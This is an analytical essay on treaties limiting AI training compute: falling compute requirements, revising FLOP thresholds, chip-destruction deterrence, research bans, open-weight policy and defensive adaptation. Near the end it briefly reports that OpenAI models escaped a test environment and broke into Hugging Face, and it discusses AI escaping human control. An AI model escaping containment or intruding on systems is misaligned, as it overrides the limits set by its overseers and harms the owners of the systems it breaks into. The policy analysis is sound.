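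Plan A deliberately lets compute grow. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, its authors say they assume that a covert Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. With 0.25% of the world's compute, such a project would advance slowly unless it had much better methods. Because methods can leak, unlike chips, the authors want most permitted progress to come from larger training runs. They still expect some progress in methods, since they doubt anyone could make advanced AI safe without it.

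This is a sensible defence against a hidden project, but it lets a government do more by openly seizing the chips on its own soil. Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". On its reading of the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase speeds up an AI-driven acceleration about fivefold, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Dangerous methods would accumulate too, because the plan's supervisory body would ban them only after their inventors had published them. A country that broke out could immediately use everything on the banned list. Gan's threat to restart one's own research would come too late against a breakout lasting days.

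### Destroying the chips instead of restarting

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that unused compute could lead to a very fast acceleration if an international agreement collapsed. Its answer in Plan A is mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the chips.

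This replaces a race between two programmes with a threat to end one of them, so the victim no longer needs enough time to catch up. It still needs to detect the violation and act within days, possibly hours. Forethought doubts that verification could be that fast and reliable when the violating government might use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in it. The violator could also disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, or copy its new models out of the data centres before the missiles arrived.

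Forethought worries most about whether the victim would carry out the threat, and Gan's game helps to explain why. In the game, the threat to restart is believable because restarting leaves the victim better off than waiting. If the victim instead destroyed the violator's chips, the violator could retaliate, and the victim would probably lose its own. The damage would extend to chip factories and robots, which could otherwise quickly replace the lost data centres, and by the 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country may keep its older chips in storage beyond the other's reach, and America's store would be ten times the size of China's, so mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. The threat stays believable only while both governments think that an uncontrolled acceleration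 would be worse than all these losses, and that view would have to survive several changes of leadership.

As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Gan's game can't be used to judge this risk because it assumes that every finding is true.

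Forethought leans toward the opposite of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If this proved wrong, they could still build data centres later, whereas few would agree to demolish ones they already depended on. A breakout would also start with far less compute than under Plan A. But the improved methods would be more likely to leak to covert projects, the danger that led the AI Futures Project to prefer adding chips.

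## Revising thresholds as capability gets cheaper

A limit fixed in FLOP loosens as methods improve, and a short formula gives the time until it permits the capability that the parties wanted to exclude. Suppose the capability needs C FLOP when they sign, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The capability then fits under the limit after

t = ln(C/L) / ln r

years. The table applies this to a dangerous capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The rate of 1.6× is the low end of what a state might gain from public methods alone, and the others cover the range of 3× to 60× that Barnett found in published estimates.

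| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits under 10²⁵ FLOP | Fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 19.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². If the compute needed for this capability falls 3× a year, then after 4.2 years a developer could ask inspectors to approve a run that reaches it, and after 8.4 years the developer could do the run without reporting it. At 60× a year, the reporting requirement would stop covering such runs after 27 months. These times depend only on the ratio of C to L, and each tenfold increase in that ratio adds about 25 months at 3× a year and seven at 60×.

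### Why the draft starts below the frontier

The formula needs a value for C, which nobody knows. Developers use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from small experiments. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that loss alone gives little information about what a model can do in the world. The predictions also assume that methods and data stay the same.

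The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing to do is brake hard. It also thought the frontier models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological weapons. It therefore set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1 million to reach and is slightly below the near-frontier models of the time. It describes even this limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available at signing.

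A government worried mainly about unemployment might want a lower cap that kept every new model weaker than the best existing one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims only to prevent unacceptably dangerous systems, which it hopes are some way above the current frontier. It chose a level below the frontier because it does not know how far above the frontier those systems are.

The starting threshold also had to be low enough to allow for progress before the agreement came into force, which the institute expected to take one or two years. About one year has passed. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B within about eight months, although those models used four to five times as much compute. At 3× a year, it would take 15 to 18 months. If the treaty came into force in 2027 with its published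 numbers, it would probably permit new models as good as the ones it was drafted to exclude.

Existing models need a separate limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but think inspectors can prevent large modifications. The draft therefore bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek used about seven times that amount to turn V3 into the May 2025 version of R1. If the compute needed for post-training falls as fast as it does for training in general, the same step would fit under the limit after 21 months if the yearly reduction is 3×, or ten months if it is 10×.

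The draft supports these limits with a register of hardware. Within 120 days, each state must declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. A cluster also counts if its chips together have more memory than 16 H100s, even if they are slower. Each state must update the register at least every 90 days.

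### Who can change the draft's limits

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They expect that a real treaty might leave them to a separate document, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements with each country. Their draft lets the technical body that coordinates inspections propose new limits without amending the treaty. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change a FLOP limit or the permitted cluster size. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

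Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus does make the limits hard to raise, but they also have to be lowered as better methods make stronger models possible within them. A government that wants stronger models can veto those reductions. The consensus rule therefore makes this agreement hard to maintain, although it would protect a treaty whose limits always allowed the same capability.

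The longer the parties wait between revisions, the further below the dangerous level they must set the limit. The draft schedules a review conference every three years, which Scher and colleagues think may be too infrequent. If the parties changed the limit only at those conferences, it would have to start at least 27 times below the dangerous level if that level falls 3× a year, and 1,000 times below if it falls 10× a year. With yearly reviews and six months to agree on each cut, the margins would be about 5 and 32 times. The emergency power shortens the delay only if both governments then confirm the Director-General's action.

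Arms control offers few examples of a limit that has to keep falling. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons, and that cap did not have to fall over time because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 set limits below what the parties already had, so navies scrapped dozens of large warships and the two superpowers retired thousands of warheads. But those governments knew in advance how much they would give up. The limits on Iran's centrifuges in years 11 to 13 of the nuclear deal are a closer example, because the permitted number had to fall as the machines improved.

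### Thresholds already in force

Two laws use training thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to ban training above the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, as the National Law Review explains.

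The Commission can change the European threshold on its own through a delegated act, and the AI Act directs it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to contest the presumption of risk.

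In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although dozens of models were about to cross it. The threshold still reflected the technology of 2023.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour a limit on compute over a test of the finished model.

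| Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Who can change it | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Not in force |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties | European Commission | No commitment to a change by April 2026 |
| California SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties | State legislature | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

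A static compute threshold can become too loose and too strict at the same time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss new models that match older ones with less compute, while still catching the older, inefficient ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes conflicting reasons to move the limit. Regulators might lower it because better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous. They might raise it because a low limit covers more start-ups and universities as powerful training runs become affordable, or because they may learn that the models just above it are harmless.

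Raising the threshold is defensible for the European Union's AI Act, which is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats this as a target that moves with the frontier, so the threshold can rise and still identify the developers that regulators most need to hear from. A renunciation, however, applies to a fixed level of capability, and its threshold has to fall as methods improve.

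### Supercomputer exports, 1996 to 2006

American export controls show how a government reacted when ordinary computers became as fast as the ones it restricted. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials measured this speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

In January 1996 the government raised the limit for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The limit for countries such as Russia and China reached 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, and 85,000 in January 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) called the January 2001 increase the president's sixth revision and attributed it to rapid advances in computing. In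 January 2002 the limit rose to 190,000, almost seven times what it had been 17 months earlier.

Officials defended the last increase by saying they expected servers with 32 Intel processors to become widely available within months. They argued that foreign companies would sell such machines if American ones could not, and noted that a buyer could link many small computers into a system as powerful as a supercomputer. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, the auditors found the increase "not adequately justified".

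GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) notes that the official justification focused on the availability of the computers. The law also required an assessment of how their possible military uses would affect national security, which officials had not provided. Two years earlier, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had found that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. By 2006 officials had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that their reasoning did not fully meet the legal requirements.

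The claim that the computers were already available was also sometimes wrong. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that China, India and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers outside the United States. American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. The US government had nevertheless relaxed its controls in 1996, relying heavily on a Stanford University study that cast doubt on how long they could last.

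These revisions were easy to make because they gave exporters more to sell and officials fewer machines to control. But the limit no longer restricted the computations it once had, and a calculation that helps to design a weapon is just as useful when more computers can perform it. Ordinary machines would put the same pressure on the limit in an AI treaty, but raising it would permit the capability that the parties had renounced. To preserve security, they would have to lower the limit instead and inspect the kind of equipment that the American government chose to release from export controls.

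### How low a limit can go

Inspectors find large data centres more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to locate and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their own limit is 16, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes inspectors probably could not enforce reliably.

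This restricts how low the training limit can practically be set, because inspectors cannot enforce a ban if a cluster they are unlikely to find could break it within months. The institute calculates that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. (It assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the earlier figure of four years.) On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 would need only 117 days. The draft's ban therefore starts close to the lowest level that inspectors could enforce against a determined violator. A lower limit would still restrain companies that obey the law, and informants might expose some that do not.

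Lowering the limit on cluster size would gain little time. Scher and colleagues suggest the parties might have to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. That would offset less than eight months of progress at 3× a year and less than four months at 10×. A limit of one chip would offset two and a half years at the slower rate. Spreading training over many sites can weaken cluster limits further. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

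A lower monitoring threshold would also catch more harmless work. The draft sets it at 10²² FLOP, about a week's computing for sixteen H100s, so that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. The same chips would reach 10²¹ in 18 hours and 10²⁰ in less than two. Above the threshold, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A few large laboratories could work under these rules, but the rules would effectively ban the work of a university group that trains a new model every afternoon.

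Exemptions would help only in part. The draft allows them for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but somebody has to judge each type of use, and a lower threshold means more judgements. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold that had fallen a hundredfold would start to cover them whether or not they were dangerous.

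Each cut to the threshold would also reopen negotiations between the parties. A government would immediately lose some permitted uses of AI in exchange for protection against a danger whose timing its experts cannot predict. Published estimates of the rate range from 3× to 60×, so a government could find a credible one to justify almost any cut it preferred. Laboratories differ greatly in the capability they get from the same compute, so a uniform reduction would hurt countries with less efficient methods more.

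Delaying a cut to the threshold is harmful because the cut applies only to future training. If the parties take two years to agree, the models that developers lawfully trained in the meantime will still exist, and no inspector can verify that every copy is gone.

### Schedules, reviews and tests

The parties could avoid repeated negotiations by writing cuts to the compute limit into the treaty. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers limits that move by rule, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. Such a rule suits a law that follows the frontier. Under a renunciation, the limit would stay the same while everyone complied, and rise if a country outside the treaty trained a model with more compute. A renouncing state needs a schedule that divides the limit by a fixed factor each year.

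Under a schedule, each cut happens unless the parties agree to stop it, so a government that wants weaker limits can't block a cut with a veto. But negotiators have to choose the rate in advance. Suppose the limit starts ten times below the dangerous level and falls 3× a year. If the compute requirement actually falls 10× a year, the margin lasts 23 months, compared with 12 under a fixed limit. If the parties schedule 10× and the true rate is 3×, after two years the limit will be 11 times lower than needed to keep the original margin.

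A sudden advance could outpace any schedule for revising thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement because a jump may come with little warning.

Expert reviewers can respond to a jump and consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as better defences against cyberattacks. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that officials review a threshold at least every couple of months. However, reviewers would need access to the newest methods, which companies tend to keep secret, and governments would still have to act on the reviewers' advice. The European Commission's hesitation suggests that legal power and expert support may not be enough to get a threshold changed, even when the change would ease the burden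 on companies.

A treaty that could limit capabilities directly would avoid some of this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer this in principle, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Tests can also miss an ability, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result greatly. A limit on effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods, would tighten automatically as methods improved, but someone would have to measure that efficiency for each developer.

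Capability tests are more useful as a trigger for lowering the compute limit. The draft lets the technical body test models trained under the permitted limits and use the results to propose new limits. For example, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP did as well as an earlier one that took 10²⁴, the body would have evidence that the compute needed had fallen tenfold and could propose a tenfold cut without needing a forecast. It could also retest old models, since new prompting methods can make a model much more capable without further training.

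The draft's rules would distort these measurements. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, which slows progress in monitored training but also keeps new methods out of the models that the body tests. The tests would therefore measure what the approved methods can achieve, while a violator would use the best methods available. A government that opposed a cut in the threshold could also have its laboratories submit mediocre models. To get a realistic measurement, the body would have to test models from countries outside the agreement and try forbidden methods itself, under tight security.

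The most promising design combines scheduled cuts with tests. The limit would fall by a factor of perhaps 3 each year. If a test showed faster progress, the next cut would come sooner, and skipping a cut would require both major powers to agree. But there is not much room for cuts. A ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 each year reaches 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, after 4.2 years. If progress forces the parties to cut the limit by a factor of 10 each year, it reaches that level in two years.

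## Slowing the fall in cost, or preparing for it

If training methods improved more slowly, the parties would have to cut their thresholds less often. A halt to frontier development might slow this improvement, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Two studies from 2025 examine how much progress depends on the computing used for such experiments, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

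### Whether progress needs ever more computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the only thing holding back better methods. In their model, efficiency, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of computing would therefore halve the growth of efficiency.

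An agreement might stop E from growing altogether. Solving the equation for a constant E gives

A(t) = A₀(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of efficiency when the freeze begins. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. The table starts from 3.5× a year, which is the estimate of past progress that Whitfill and his co-authors derive from their model.

| Compute for experiments | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a hundredfold gain |
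|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Frozen, β = 0.5 | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| Frozen, β = 1 | 7.2 years | 79 years |

The two values of β are only examples, because steady past growth is enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not either constant. Still, a training limit set ten times below what a dangerous capability requires would last about two to four times as long under a freeze.

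The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether the length of task a model can complete rises with training compute at the same rate in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well. But this tests the link between training compute and capability, not whether experiments lead to better methods. Computing and methods advanced together until 2025, as did much else in the industry, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which caused which. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers some indirect support, noting that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

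The basic model also assumes that automated researchers cannot make up for scarce chips. An appendix relaxes this assumption by adding research labour. Suppose labour and experiments count equally and had been growing at the same rate. If AI kept labour growing while experiments stood still, methods would still improve by about 1.9× a year.

### Innovations that needed little computing

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps on compute or hardware speed.

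About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. The transformer would have been well within these limits. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight much older chips, and sixteen H100s at half speed could repeat them in under an hour and a half. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and did not require training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading a large model across many chips, ran on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

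Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips will probably not slow it much in rival states either. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea works in a large model, so the true compute requirements may have been much higher. They also leave out post-training and closed laboratories' unpublished work. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and they would have had more reason under a cap.

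Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If most of the gain comes from a few ideas, the effect of a cap depends on whether it happens to block them.

The two studies can be reconciled, because Barnett describes what past innovations used, while the model concerns what happens as new ones become harder to find. His data also fit the model. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5× a year, much faster than falling chip prices can explain. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight H100s would block far more than half of innovations. A fixed limit on research computing may therefore become stricter over time, even as a fixed limit on training becomes looser.

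Barnett suggests that the scarcity created by strong caps might also push researchers toward methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful for small models. Those methods are the greatest threat to an agreement built on training thresholds.

The draft treaty does not impose such a cap. It limits single training runs and unmonitored clusters, but a laboratory could run any number of small experiments in a monitored data centre. Progress in methods would therefore slow mainly because of the draft's ban on research.

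### Banning research and checking the ban

Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, along with research that would make their proposed agreement harder to verify. One of their reasons, beyond the steady fall in compute requirements, is that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far fewer chips. They concede that the agreement would fail if one of these approaches succeeded.

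Inspectors would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They could also check monitored training runs against the list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden work. But this check would not cover runs below 10²² FLOP, and the transformer's inventors used less than a hundredth of that amount. A small team could therefore still discover a new method, though the list could stop a developer from using it in a medium-sized run.

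The number of people to watch is manageable. If 10,000 researchers could advance the frontier, interviewing each one twice a year would take about 80 interviews per working day. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, regards this small population as an advantage, but he also describes how a government could lose that advantage. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes, and a state with no such programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none.

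Automated research would remove most of this advantage, because a government does not have to recruit an AI model, and the model cannot blow the whistle as an employee can. Inspectors would have to check how people use permitted models, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new one. Barnett therefore wants governments to impose limits before models that can automate research exist.

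Another reason to act early is that the failure of a research ban would, in his assessment, be difficult to reverse. If a ban lapsed for two years, a government could bring researchers back under supervision, but it would be almost impossible to undo the progress they had made. Since nobody can say in advance how much progress would be too much, he recommends measures that cost little now, such as making chips that report their location and selling small buyers cloud access instead of hardware. These measures would make a later halt easier to enforce, but they would not slow the improvement of methods in the meantime.

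A limit on publication is milder than a ban on research. Companies could keep improving their methods, but the improvements would reach other countries more slowly. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Secrecy could remove much of the 1.6× to 4× a year that a renouncing state might gain from public methods. But leading companies already hide many of their best ideas, so a new rule would affect universities and developers of open models most. It would also keep new methods from the independent experts who must judge when a threshold is out of date.

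### What the restrictions would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their ban would have to cover a fairly broad range of work in AI. Because better methods also make existing models cheaper to run, the ban would deny hospitals and companies savings that are harmless in themselves. People would also go without the benefits of more capable systems, possibly for decades.

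Tracking researchers and monitoring training also gives governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, perhaps only one to ten people. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. A reader who doubts that it will come soon would be accepting surveillance of scientists to guard against a remote danger.

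Critics also doubt that such controls would work. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Frontier training has a comparable bottleneck in large clusters of advanced chips, but it becomes less restrictive as the compute requirement falls.

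Restrictions on releasing weights also have drawbacks. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These examples support open development in general, but a renunciation does not need to stop small specialised models. An agreement could restrict only releases near or above the renounced level.

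### The American debate over open weights

The US government considered restrictions on open models throughout the second half of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's closed models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality and abruptly disabled both models worldwide. A company cannot disable a model worldwide once it has published the weights.

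The argument over open weights broke out in July, when Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused its developer, Moonshot, of covertly distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned sanctions, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In the version on Microsoft's website, they ask for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

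In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides had money at stake, because Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

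Experts disagree about how much a crackdown on distillation would slow followers. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Uren cites an OpenAI strategist who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and a researcher who thinks it is becoming less important.

The US government moved away from a ban. In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary safety reviews (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation and was relying on limits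 on public procurement while companies built technical defences (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Concern continued in November, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report calling for an American alternative to Chinese open models and better knowledge of where companies use them. In December, a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to Dille (2026).

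Most of this debate concerns which models Americans should use and who profits from them. None of these measures would stop a foreign government from downloading a model. For a renunciation, the important decision comes before release, because a release cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looks for a path between full openness and closure for this reason. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but would not exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Amodei's mandatory tests could implement such a policy if a failed test blocked the release.

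The tests would also have to cover China, as Amodei acknowledges. An essay in Just Security argues that closing American open-weight development alone would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push users toward Chinese models. The Chinese government may restrict releases for its own reasons. Uren reports that it was considering export controls on open-weight models, and he expects it to grow uncomfortable as the models become better at hacking. Since Chinese companies make the best open models, such controls would limit a renouncing state's options more than anything Washington has adopted.

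### Using the interval to build defences

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues for preparing instead. She thinks governments can keep track of the frontier for a long time, because only a few companies can afford the largest systems, but cannot contain a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, once it has become cheap. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

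Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period from when experts can clearly foresee a capability until it becomes widely available. She says governments and companies should use this period to build defences. In cybersecurity, they could train the operators of power and water systems and add the best models' abilities to widely used defensive software. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

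Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Toner disagrees with supporters of restrictions less than it first appears. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability because they lengthen the buffer, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation in fact want a delay of a year or two. She objects to trying to hold back a fixed capability indefinitely, which is what a renunciation attempts once others have moved past the renounced level.

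She acknowledges limits to her strategy. It deals with people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, the danger the draft treaty is meant to prevent. Very fast progress could also bring several threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous.

The buffer may already be shorter than she expected. She had described open models as following private ones by months or years. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that an open Chinese model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

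### When attack is easier than defence

Both strategies face their hardest test where an attack is cheap and the defence is slow. Suppose experts foresee a capability f months before the first model has it, and it becomes widely available ℓ months after that. If the defence takes D months to build, people remain exposed for

D − (f + ℓ)

months. Forecasting raises f, restrictions raise ℓ, and preparation done in advance lowers D.

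Cybersecurity is the easier case because a defender can distribute a software fix within days, although replacing old systems takes far longer. Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Uren, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days. But attackers can use open models too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an intruder used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks that autumn.

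Biology is harder, since better models do little to speed up making and distributing vaccines. Amodei expects defence to take years even in the best case, and worries that widely available materials could be enough for an attack. If the defence took three years, experts had a year's warning before the capability first appeared, and it spread five months after that, people would be exposed for 19 months. Restrictions that tripled the time before it spread to 15 months would cut the exposure to nine months. Delay would help considerably but would not be enough without earlier preparation.

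The restrictions in the draft treaty might not achieve even that delay. They target general-purpose AI and allow narrow scientific models, some of which need very little compute. A government worried about engineered viruses would have to control those models separately or concentrate on something that better methods do not make cheaper. It could screen DNA orders, for example, because an attacker needs physical material however good the model is. Screening fails if Amodei is right that common materials will be enough. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation would still help in that case, because they work against many airborne viruses and governments can put them in place before anyone knows which virus is coming.

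Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. They give no way to check this. If such a technology exists, D has no finite value and no buffer is long enough. Governments would then have to prevent the capability from spreading at all, and each fall in the cost of building it would make that harder.
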